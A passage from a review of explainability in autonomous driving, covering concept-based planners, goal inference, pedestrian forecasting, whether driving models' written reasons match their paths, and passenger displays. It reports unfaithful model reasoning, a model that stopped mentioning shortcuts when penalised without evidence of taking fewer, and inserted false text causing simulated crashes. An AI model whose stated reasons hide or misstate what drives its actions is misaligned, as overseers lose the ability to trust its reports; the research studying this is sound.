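A harder problem is leakage, where a concept's value may contain more information than its name suggests. Mahinpei (2021) showed that leakage occurs in models of this general type, that the obvious remedies do not fully work, and that the resulting explanations can mislead. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness in concept bottleneck models, the family from which CW-Net borrows its design. De Santis, a researcher on another such model, told MIT News that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

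This could happen in CW-Net. Suppose one path is smooth and another is jerky, but the list of concepts doesn't include smoothness. If the classifier gave the smooth path 0.412 for "close to cyclist" and the jerky path 0.414, the scoring layer could use that difference to pick the smooth one. The display would show 41% for both paths, and the explanation would refer to a cyclist even though the reason was comfort.

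The published numbers make some leakage plausible. If most of the classifier's positive calls are false alarms, and the scoring layer receives only the classifier's output, it is surprising that the car performs within 1% of the original. Another possible explanation is that most driving is easy and even a poor concept can rank paths sensibly. An engineer could test for leakage by rounding every concept value to the nearest tenth, or replacing it with a human's label, and rerunning the benchmark. If the driving got much worse, the planner had been relying on information that the concept names don't convey. Removing that information might be undesirable, though, because a short list of concepts probably can't describe everything a good driver considers.

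CW-Net also doesn't explain why a concept's value rose, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. It can attribute a stop to the scene's resemblance to training scenes labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", but it doesn't show what made the scene resemble them. An engineer could apply attribution methods to the classifier, but would face the same difficulties as with any other network.

### Explaining a decision by other people's goals

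A planner can avoid some of these problems if it reasons about goals from the start. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2021) presents one such planner, called IGP2. It assumes that other drivers are taking a reasonably efficient route to a destination, and infers which destination would explain what they have done so far.

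For each possible goal $G$, such as an exit from a junction, IGP2 plans two routes. One is the best route from where the vehicle was first seen, with cost $c_{\text{best}}$. The other follows what the vehicle actually did and then continues to the goal as efficiently as possible, with cost $c_{\text{obs}}$. In simplified form, the probability of the goal is

$$P(G \mid \text{motion}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-\beta\,(c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{best}})},$$

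where $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and $\beta$ sets how efficient the method expects drivers to be. A goal loses probability if the vehicle's behaviour would have been a waste of effort on the way there.

Suppose a van ahead slows down before a junction, and cost is travel time. Slowing loses the van 2 seconds if it is going straight on, but only 0.2 seconds if it is turning off, because it would have had to slow anyway. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the two goals get weights of $e^{-2} = 0.14$ and $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$, so the probability of a turn is 0.86. Anyone can follow that reasoning and object to it, for example because the van may have slowed for a cat.

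IGP2 then searches through sequences of named manoeuvres for its own car, such as "change lane left" or "continue", and simulates how each sequence would turn out given other vehicles' likely goals. In simulated towns, inferring these goals let it drive more efficiently than simpler planners, for example by pulling out when another vehicle was about to turn off. The tests didn't include the strongest neural planners, so they don't show how much performance a planner loses by being readable in this way.

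Gyevnar and colleagues used the search to generate explanations in ordinary sentences. With their 2022 method, a passenger could ask why the car had changed lane and get an answer such as "because the van ahead is probably turning off and would have slowed us down". A 2024 version, CEMA, goes back to shortly before the decision and simulates it many times with the other road users behaving differently. It then looks for what differs between the simulations where the car made the same choice and those where it didn't. If the car changes lane in nearly every run where the van slows and almost none where it doesn't, CEMA includes the van's slowing in the explanation.

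CEMA identified the right causes in simulated scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. It needs only a model that can simulate the traffic forward, so an engineer could use it with planners other than IGP2. But its explanations depend on the accuracy of that model, and it can't cite a cause the model leaves out, such as a cat that makes a van driver brake.

In a user study, people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as good ones written by other people. Gyevnar and colleagues, including Lucas and Albrecht, later studied what people want from such explanations. They had 54 people explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 scenarios and 382 others judge the explanations. The judges preferred explanations that gave a purpose ("to let the pedestrian cross") to ones that described how things could have gone differently.

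The explanation "With a crossing probability of 0.20 the car would have held its speed" is easy to check, but passengers may well prefer one that gives a purpose, such as "It slowed to leave room for the pedestrian". Explanations of a planner like IGP2 can give the real purpose, because its goals and costs are written down. With an ordinary neural planner, a stated purpose may justify the action without being the real reason for it.

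The greatest weakness of goal-based methods is the list of goals. Uber's test car in Tempe also relied on such a list, and although engineers could read its rules, no one had fixed them before the crash.

### Forces and the limits of movement

Pedestrians rarely follow lanes, so forecasters that build in prior knowledge often use a different idea for them. The social force model, which Helbing and Molnár proposed in 1995, treats a walker as if several forces were acting on them. In a simple version, the walker's acceleration is

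$$a = \frac{v_{\text{want}} - v}{T} + \sum_j A\, e^{-d_j/B}\, n_j.$$

The first term pulls the walker's velocity $v$ towards their desired velocity over a time of about $T$. The second pushes them away from each nearby person $j$, in direction $n_j$, more weakly as the distance $d_j$ grows. $A$ sets the strength of the push and $B$ sets its range.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.0 m/s, would like to walk at 1.4 m/s and adjusts in about half a second. The first term is then 0.8 m/s². If someone is standing 1 m directly ahead, with $A$ at 2 m/s² and $B$ at 0.5 m, the repulsion is 0.27 m/s². The pedestrian therefore speeds up at 0.53 m/s², and an engineer can say exactly how much the other person reduced that figure. The attribution studies did not get such a clear answer from any neural forecaster. But real people do not behave much like particles that repel each other, and the formula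 alone misses a great deal of what they do.

Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues tried to combine such knowledge with a neural network in TPK, a 2025 forecaster for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A rule based on social forces scores how important each road user should be to every other, and these scores guide the part of the network that handles interactions. The network outputs quantities such as acceleration rather than positions, and a set of equations for each type of road user turns them into a path.

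Those equations rule out impossible forecasts. If the limit on a pedestrian's acceleration is 3 m/s², someone standing at the kerb can be at most 1.5 m into the road after one second, whatever the network computes. An ordinary forecaster has no such limit and can put the pedestrian anywhere.

Baden and colleagues used the Argoverse 2 driving dataset to compare TPK with HPTR, the neural forecaster they had based it on. TPK's movement equations made the forecasts slightly less accurate but removed the physically impossible paths, which appeared in both HPTR's output and the recorded data. A forecaster that reproduces errors in the recordings can score better than one that doesn't, so part of the measured drop in accuracy may not reflect worse forecasts.

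They also found that wrong forecasts tended to come with larger departures from the rule about which road users should matter. A large departure could be a useful warning, but it is weaker as an explanation, because the rule guides the network's attention without fixing the forecast. A deletion test would still have to show that the forecast depends on the road users the network attends to. The movement equations explain why the pedestrian can't be 3 m into the road after a second, but not why the forecaster predicts that they will step off the kerb at all.

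### Walking as a series of choices

Economists have long used discrete choice models to predict whether commuters will take the bus or the car. The same mathematics can predict a pedestrian's next move. Each option $k$ gets a score, $V_k$, which is a weighted sum of things like distance and speed, and its probability is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

The weights, or coefficients, come from recordings of real people. There are few enough of them to print in a table.

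An invented model can reproduce the forecast in the shared scene. In this model, "stays" scores 0 and "walks along the pavement" scores −1.79. The score for "crosses" is −2.49, plus 0.6 for every second until the car arrives. The car is 3 seconds away.

| Option | Score | $e^{V}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Crosses | −2.49 + 0.6 × 3 = −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Walks along the pavement | −1.79 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

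This explains why "crosses" got 0.30, which a neural forecaster leaves unexplained. Each extra second before the car arrives multiplies the odds of crossing rather than staying by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. If the car were 4 seconds away, the probability of crossing would be 0.44. We can work this out without running an experiment on the model.

The coefficient describes exactly how the model uses the gap in its forecast, but it may still be wrong about how the gap affects pedestrians. If the people in the recordings who faced short gaps were mostly elderly, an effect of age could appear in the model as an effect of the gap. The forecast also depends on how the options are divided. Splitting "walks along the pavement" into "walks left" and "walks right", each with a score of −1.79, would lower the probability of crossing from 0.30 to 0.27 although nothing about the pedestrian had changed. Modellers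 correct for this well-known flaw by grouping similar options, which makes the formula harder to read.

Real models of this kind predict one step at a time. *Specification, Estimation and Validation of a Pedestrian Walking Behavior Model* (Robin, Antonini and colleagues, 2009) gives the walker 33 options for the next step, which combine 11 directions with three speeds. An option scores higher for keeping the same direction and for heading towards the destination, and the score also accounts for people to follow or avoid. A car usually doesn't know a pedestrian's destination, so it would have to guess one of the most important inputs.

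Neural forecasters generally predict positions more accurately than such hand-built models. *Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, 2021) therefore combines the two. A discrete choice model predicts the pedestrian's broad intention, and a neural network adjusts the resulting path to fit the scene. On TrajNet++, a benchmark of interacting pedestrians, the combination was about as accurate as purely neural models.

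The adjustment itself is not readable. The coefficients still explain nearly everything if it moves a predicted position by 10 cm, but very little if it moves a pedestrian's predicted position from the pavement into the car's lane. The coefficients would look equally convincing in both cases, so a forecaster of this type ought to report the size of the adjustment with every forecast.

### What readability costs

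| Approach | What becomes readable | What stays unreadable | Reported cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | The concepts behind the planner's choice of path | Why a concept's value rose, and what else it carries | Less than 1% on nuPlan |
| IGP2 with causal sentences | The inferred goals of others and the car's own reasons | How detection produced the tracks | Unclear, since its rivals were simpler planners |
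| TPK | Who should matter to whom, and the limits on movement | Most of what the network learned about intentions | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Discrete choice with a neural adjustment | The reasons for a pedestrian's broad intention | The adjustment | Little or none on TrajNet++ |

Readable designs seem to lose little average accuracy, at least when they keep a neural network for part of the work. This weakens the argument that requiring readable systems would lead to more deaths, although all the figures come from benchmarks, which contain few of the rare situations in which people die. A fixed list of concepts or goals may do most of its harm in those situations.

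Much of the work is in maintaining the lists of concepts. Somebody has to decide to include "person in a wheelchair", find examples and check that the classifier works on them. Software that recognises objects in images can now produce many concept labels with little manual effort, but somebody still has to notice that a concept is missing.

For the shared scene, the most useful combination would probably be a discrete choice forecaster feeding the planner that weighs costs. Engineers could then use arithmetic to trace the gentle braking to the probability of 0.30, and that probability to the 3-second gap. They could not trace it further back, because the classification of the shape at the kerb as a pedestrian would still come from a neural network.

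## Can a vehicle's own written account of its driving be trusted?

Some driving models write a sentence about what they are doing and why. In the shared scene, such a model might write "Slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb". This sentence is easier to read than CW-Net's percentages, but it may have no bearing on the path the model chooses. CW-Net's scoring layer, by contrast, receives only the concept values.

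### From commentary to control

The London company Wayve launched an early model of this kind, LINGO-1, in September 2023. Wayve trained it on expert drivers' spoken commentary as they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. Wayve's *Robot car talk* adds that people could ask it what had affected a driving decision. LINGO-1 was "open-loop", meaning its output did not control the car, so it was learning what a driver would probably say about a scene. In April 2024, its successor, LINGO-2, combined language and driving in one model. Automotive World describes it as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

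A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, usually with some text, and outputs both text and a path for the car, but the path may not depend on the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs generate both from the same visual features without using the text to generate the path. In those designs, the text may be an after-the-fact explanation.

### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

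Alpamayo, a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses the text it writes as an input when it plans the vehicle's path. NVIDIA has released the models openly, so other researchers have tested them heavily. NVIDIA's technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes the Chain of Causation dataset, a training set of 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the driving.

To write a reason, an annotator starts from a moment about half a second before the recorded car changes its behaviour. They watch the two seconds of video before that moment and list anything that might matter, such as a red light or a person near a crosswalk. They then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, pick at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking them to the listed causes. This order stops annotators from citing something the driver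 could not yet have seen. People label or check about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

The written reasons that a model learns from are careful guesses, because nobody asked the drivers why they acted as they did. A driver who slowed near a pedestrian, for example, may have been looking for a parking space. Even a model that learned from these reasons perfectly would still produce guesses. NVIDIA reports that its structured reasons scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones, but GPT-5 did the scoring and may have written some of the reasons. Its judgments matched those of human graders 92% of the time.

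During training, the model learns to predict the reason from the observations, and then the path from both. In simplified form, it minimises

$$-\log p(r \mid o) - \log p(a \mid o, r),$$

where $o$ is the camera images and the car's recent motion, $r$ is the written reason and $a$ is the path, expressed as accelerations and curvatures. The second term lets the path depend on the reason but doesn't require it. If the images are enough to predict that a driver would brake, the model can ignore the sentence entirely.

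NVIDIA tried to make the model's stated reasons match its driving more closely through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for a scene and training favours those with higher rewards. For one reward, a large language model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the reference. For another, software converts the path into simple manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the sentence, and awards 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. The results below are for a small version of the model.

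| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement of words and path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With a reward for agreement too | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward too | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The most worrying row shows that when NVIDIA rewarded only good reasons, the sentences improved a great deal but agreed less with the path. Google described a related problem in October 2026. After a training run accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model openly discussed 61% fewer of them, but this did not show that it took fewer.

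Other models also seem to reach only about this level of agreement with supervised training alone. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) reports 62% and 67% for two such models, using its own measure of agreement. Alpamayo's rise to 0.85 is large, but part of it may come from more standard wording, because sentences that the software cannot interpret score 0.

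Writing reasons seems to help Alpamayo drive. On difficult recordings, its path error was 0.868 m, compared with 0.994 m for a version trained only on paths. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning. They compared Alpamayo's output on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasons had not changed or had become worse, so better driving is poor evidence that the reasons are true.

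### How a written reason can fail

| Failure | The model writes | What happened in the shared scene |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is false about the scene | "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing the road" | The pedestrian was standing at the kerb |
| The reason is true but did not affect the path | "Slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb" | The model braked for a speed bump and would have braked with the kerb empty |
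| The reason contradicts the path | "Slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb" | The path kept the car at 10 m/s |

A vehicle's explanation can be wrong about the street and still accurately reflect how the model made its decision, as when CW-Net reported a stopped vehicle near a traffic cone but no such vehicle was there.

False reasons are common, at least in varied and demanding scenes. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, the newer model, in simulations rebuilt from real drives. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, 43 of them because of a false or unsupported claim about the scene. One output gave the reason as keeping distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of staying in lane, but in only 16 of 42 cases of changing lane. The researchers chose scenes for variety,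 so the overall rate does not apply to ordinary driving.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse agreement between what a model writes and how it drives. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected from a coin toss. For AutoVLA, a research model tested on another dataset, the path matched the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes.

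The Alpamayo figure probably makes the model's written accounts seem less consistent with its driving than they are. Yu and colleagues describe a case where the model wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. The car did move left within its lane, but the road curved right, so its path ended 6.58 m to the right of its original heading. A test based only on the path's endpoint could count that as a contradiction. This problem would matter less for full turns, which move a car much further sideways.

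### Editing the words and editing the street

A stated reason can be true without having affected the car's path, so an engineer has to run an experiment to find out whether it did. To test whether the written explanation affects the path, the engineer can change the explanation and generate the path again. If the explanation mentions a pedestrian, the engineer can also erase the pedestrian from the images and check whether the path changes.

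The two tests can give different answers. Suppose the sight of a pedestrian caused the vehicle both to brake and to write "Slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb", but the sentence had no effect on the path. Editing the sentence would then leave the path unchanged, yet the original would still be faithful because it names what caused the braking. An explanation may therefore be true even when editing it has little effect on the driving.

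Manalu and colleagues replaced the written reasons of two research models, AutoVLA and ORION, with reasons that called for a different manoeuvre. After they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, the change in meaning had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of that effect. The models reacted more to whether there was normal text than to what it meant.

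In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the written account had 14% to 19% as much effect as blanking the cameras. The researchers call the link between the account and the driving weak, which seems slightly too harsh for this model. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all its information about the street, and the most effective edit to the account moved the end of the path 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, over half the width of a typical lane.

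When the object named in a reason was erased, it never appeared in the new reason, which is encouraging. But the path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it was nudging left because of another vehicle. The path stayed about the same, so the truck was probably not the reason for the first path either.

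In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested written accounts in a driving simulator, where small effects can build up. ORION's words agreed with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then inserted a passage that ORION had written while braking, and it shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps. Shuffling the passage into nonsense shortened the path almost as often (81.4%), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect on distance. The words and actions agreed because both responded to the same images.

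Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty street, inserted text about a pedestrian made it travel 14.9 m less in 5.9 seconds. The researchers then placed a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulator and kept inserting text that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four runs, although it had always stopped without the inserted text. When a stopped car filled the lane instead, the false text had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits because the simulator's images are unlike those Alpamayo learned from, which probably made it rely more on the text.

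A written account explains a car's path better if it also steers the car, but a false sentence can then cause a crash. In the same simulator, when a pedestrian was in the car's lane, 17% to 19% of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs mentioned things that weren't there.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the camera input instead, and found that Alpamayo-R1's path shifted 5.3 times as far when the disturbance also changed the stated reason (21.8 m against 4.1 m). A worse disturbance could easily change both the reason and the path, so the result doesn't show that the reason influenced the path.

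### Asking about causes directly

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can answer questions about causes, and whether their paths match their answers. The benchmark has 7,285 questions at four levels and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, all based on nuScenes recordings. It classifies each object by its effect on the car. An object is "active" if removing it would change what the car does, like the pedestrian in the shared scene. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but could within half a second, and a "distractor" if it is visible but irrelevant.

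| Level | A question of this kind about the shared scene |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Which objects are affecting the car? |
| Association | Are cars more likely to be slowing when someone is standing at the kerb? |
| Intervention | If the pedestrian stepped into the road, would the car stop? |
| Counterfactual | The car slowed. Would it have slowed if the pedestrian had not been there? |

The results cover ten driving models and three general-purpose models (marked with an asterisk). Path error is the average distance from the recorded path over 3 seconds. The last column gives the distance from the reference path when a question described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red.

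| Model | Correct answers | Path error | Path error after a described change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2* | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| Qwen3-VL* | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 4.34 m |
| InternVL-3.5* | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 4.81 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m |
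| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | 4.53 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 5.07 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m |

Four driving models scored below the 45.8% that random guessing would get. Alpamayo 1.5's paths were among the better ones, but it scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues pair it with. Some of that gap may be due to answer format, because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong and a model tuned to write one sentence about its driving may have become bad at answering yes or no.

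Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between correct answers and path error, and concluded that language and driving are decoupled. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular model's words and path share a cause. The last column is more direct evidence. After a described change, many models kept roughly their original path, swerved wildly or stopped. Software generated the reference paths, so each is only one reasonable response to the change.

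The researchers also replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 with contradictory instructions in a single scene, and its path did not change. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with the simulator crashes, because a model's written reasoning can have no effect on its path when the images are clear but change it when the images are unfamiliar or the obstacle is easy to miss. The moderate average effect on real recordings fits that explanation, though one scene cannot settle the matter.

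### What written accounts are useful for

An engineer can search a year of logs for "pedestrian at the kerb" much more easily than for a pattern of coordinates. The search will miss some events because models leave things out of their written accounts. In the simulator tests, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a pedestrian standing or walking in its own lane only 76% to 86% of the time. If the system also keeps a record of detected objects, searching that too would catch many of the missed events.

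The sentences are also an easy source of hypotheses. A busy street may contain dozens of objects that could have caused the braking, and an engineer can start by erasing the one that the sentence names. If the car still brakes, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

A third use is to compare the car's written reasons with its path while it is driving. Yu and colleagues had language models make this comparison, giving them information about the car's position in its lane. The best version flagged 7 of 9 unsafe paths but also raised 18 false alarms on 91 safe ones, far too many for a system that replans several times a second. People had also already removed the unreliable reasons, an advantage the system would not have on the road. The two unsafe paths it missed matched their reasons, so checking for agreement could not be expected to catch them.

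Agreement between a model's written account and its driving can't prove that the account is faithful either. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful model's observations, reasons and path must all be consistent, but that a model can pass every consistency check while computing its path some other way. They trained a model to be more consistent, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to unusual changes in the scene. This is an improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that any single sentence of the model's account is faithful.

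In the shared scene, the written account "Slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb" would not establish that the car would have kept its speed on an empty street. It also would not show what probability the model assigned to the pedestrian crossing, or whether the car would have slowed for a speed bump too.

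## How should predictions be shown to passengers, drivers and remote operators?

A car that computes a probability of crossing can show it on a screen, but any display has to leave out most of the forecast. The forecast in the shared scene has three futures, each with a probability and a spread around every predicted position, and a passenger who wonders why the car is slowing may look for only a second or two. These omissions can mislead people even if everything on the display is accurate.

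### Ways of drawing an uncertain future

| Form | What it would show for the pedestrian at the kerb | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One line, for the most likely future | Nothing, because "stays" has no length | The 0.30 chance of crossing, which led to the braking |
| A line for each future | One line across the road and one along the pavement | "Stays", the likeliest future |
| Fan or cone | A wedge spreading from the kerb into the road | The fact that the futures are separate |
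| Heat map | A bright spot at the kerb and a faint smear over the road | The true size of the chance of crossing |
| Icon above the head | "May cross" or "staying" | The probability, and where the person would go |
| Sentence | "Slowing in case this person crosses" | Positions and times |

Lines work well for showing the predicted paths of vehicles, which are usually moving. A pedestrian who stays still has no path to draw, so a display that shows every possible future as a line would omit that possibility and show the pedestrian only crossing or walking away.

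Heat maps can mislead viewers about how likely each outcome is, because brightness normally represents probability per square metre. Suppose a pedestrian has a 60% chance of staying within 1 m² of pavement and a 30% chance of crossing, which could put them anywhere in 6 m² of road, depending on when they set off. The brightness is then 0.60 at the kerb and 0.05 on the road, so the kerb looks twelve times as bright even though staying is only twice as likely as crossing.

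An icon needs a probability threshold at which it changes from "staying" to "may cross". If the threshold were 0.50, the icon would still show "staying" when the car began to brake, because the planner in the scene starts to brake at about 0.24. That figure would be a better threshold, but it depends on speed and distance, so the planner would have to update the icon's threshold continually.

A display can also show the probability as a number, a line width or a colour. A number is precise, but a forecaster's probabilities are often too inaccurate to justify showing "30%". Viewers can mistake a wide line for the space a person will occupy. Colour needs a key, which a passenger may not have read.

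Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, tested several of these choices on 280 people in the United States. Each person watched one of 13 versions of a simulated two-minute ride. Twelve versions showed predicted vehicle paths on the road as a line, a double line or a cone. Depending on the version, the paths changed from blue to red as the prediction became less certain, faded out, did both or did neither. The thirteenth showed no paths.

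No version significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental load compared with showing no paths. People rated their understanding of the situation higher with the single line (14.4) than with the other two shapes (about 12.9), and fading lowered these ratings. The experiment doesn't show that colour conveys uncertainty best, although the researchers claim this in the abstract. They found no clear winner and chose a coloured line partly because of earlier work.

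The single line may have been easiest to understand because it contained the least information. The simulated car also predicted everything correctly, so viewers never saw a case where knowing the uncertainty would have helped.

### What a passenger and a safety driver could see

In the shared scene, a passenger's screen could outline the pedestrian, draw the car's planned path and add "Slowing in case this person crosses". Leaving out the numbers makes the message true of more cars. It is a faithful explanation for both cars compared at the end of the first section, while "30% chance" was faithful for only one.

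The wording is also still true if the pedestrian never moves. A screen that announced "Pedestrian crossing" would be wrong about seven times in ten, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Either message would mislead the passenger if the car were really slowing for a speed bump.

*AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this choice of content. In a driving simulator study with a very small sample of 18 people, trust depended heavily on seeing the car's decisions and the other road users, and less on information about the location.

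A safety driver, with at most 1.75 seconds to act, needs a display that is quicker to read than a sentence. It might outline everyone the car has detected and, for each person in or near its path, use a bar to show how hard the car would have to brake to stop short of them. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the bar would start at 1.7 m/s². After one second, it would rise to 2.0 if the car braked gently or 2.5 if it held its speed. At 4 m/s², the driver would know that this was the last chance to stop with firm braking.

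The bar doesn't use the forecast's probabilities, so it would still work if they were wrong. But it would mislead the driver about anyone the car had not detected, because the display would look the same as it does when the street is empty. The driver therefore has to keep watching the road, and a display that draws their eyes away from it could do more harm than good.

### What happened when people saw predictions

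Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test, reported in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*. They used a phone to film a ride through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and made eight versions of the video, one for each combination of three overlays switched on or off. Each of 216 people in the United States watched one version and imagined being a passenger.

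The detection overlay coloured in people, vehicles and signs. The prediction overlay showed a circle above each pedestrian, dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying and yellow for unclear, and arrows for the paths of vehicles. The third overlay showed similar arrows for the car's own plan. Neural networks produced the detections and the pedestrian predictions, and both contained flicker and mistakes. The researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand.

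Average mental load was 12.4 out of 20 when predictions were shown and 9.9 without them, and people found the view more cluttered with predictions. They also thought the car was worse at recognising pedestrians (4.5 out of 7 with predictions, 5.7 without) and worse at steering, although the driving was identical in every version. Showing the car's planned path lowered trust from 3.5 to 3.1 out of 5. No overlay changed people's self-rated overall awareness of the situation.

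A year later, the second experiment in the 2023 paper produced nearly the opposite result. Colley and colleagues recorded a drive with a test vehicle's sensors and ran a real forecaster and planner on the data. The forecaster predicted six possible paths for each vehicle over the next 3 seconds, but the video showed only the most likely one to avoid clutter. The 238 viewers saw the other vehicles' predicted paths, the car's own plan, both or neither.

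| What the screen added | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for other road users | Higher mental load, more clutter, lower ratings of the car's abilities | No effect on trust or mental load; higher ratings of steering, braking and acceleration |
| The car's planned path | Trust fell from 3.5 to 3.1 | Trust rose from 3.4 to 3.7 |
| Either | No change in overall awareness of the situation | No change in overall awareness of the situation |

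Chance is a poor explanation for the reversal. If showing the planned path had no effect on trust, differences this large would appear in about one in 1,000 experiments like the first study and four in 1,000 like the second. The setting may have mattered, since the later video showed a calmer town and predictions only for vehicles. Viewers in the later study also had a key to the colours, but the instructions quoted in the earlier paper do not include one. Without a key, viewers might well have mistaken pink arrows in front of the car for a warning.

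A person was driving the car in the 2023 video, so the software had not influenced the steering and braking, but the predicted paths still raised viewers' ratings of both. The 2022 overlays lowered such ratings, also without changing the driving. In both studies, people seem to have judged the car partly by how competent the graphics looked.

The 2023 abstract also claims that seeing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer, but the results section reports no significant difference in perceived safety.

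In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed fifty people videos with detections and pedestrian predictions twice a day for three days, to see how reactions changed as the novelty wore off. Trust and perceived safety rose, though participants may simply have got used to the videos. They had mixed reactions to unstable detections and predictions, and wanted to see the car's intended path. Viewers still had to learn what the colours meant. In this paper's key, a yellow sign meant that a pedestrian would cross, while in the 2022 study yellow meant uncertainty.

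The case for showing the car's own plan is moderately good, but the case for always showing everyone else's predicted movements is weak, at least for passengers.

### What to tell people, and when

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), a Stanford study, compared telling drivers what a car was doing with telling them why. In the study, 64 students drove a simulator that braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, a voice announced what it was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or nothing.

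Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.8 times. Those who heard both messages did so an average of 1.1 times, but felt more negative about the drive. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged people to leave the driving to the car, and that two pieces of information at once were hard to take in. The result needs repeating because each group had 16 people and only one of six safety measures showed a significant effect. The study also tested people who were still steering, unlike robotaxi passengers.

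Whether people can check the information they are shown may matter a good deal. In a simulator study with 28 people, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that drivers who could verify the system's information trusted it more and rejected fewer of its overtaking manoeuvres. Drivers and passengers can check "Obstacle ahead" or the detection of a pedestrian by looking through the windscreen. To check a 30% chance that a pedestrian will cross, they would have to watch many pedestrians given that prediction and count how many crossed.

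*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) examined the timing of explanations. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated, fully self-driving car. The car explained its actions 7 seconds beforehand, explained them within a second afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission first. Trust ratings were highest when the explanation came beforehand, but their average across the before and after conditions was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental load did not differ significantly either. Each condition had its own three events, such as a police car approaching or a truck stopping abruptly, so the events may account for some of the difference in trust.

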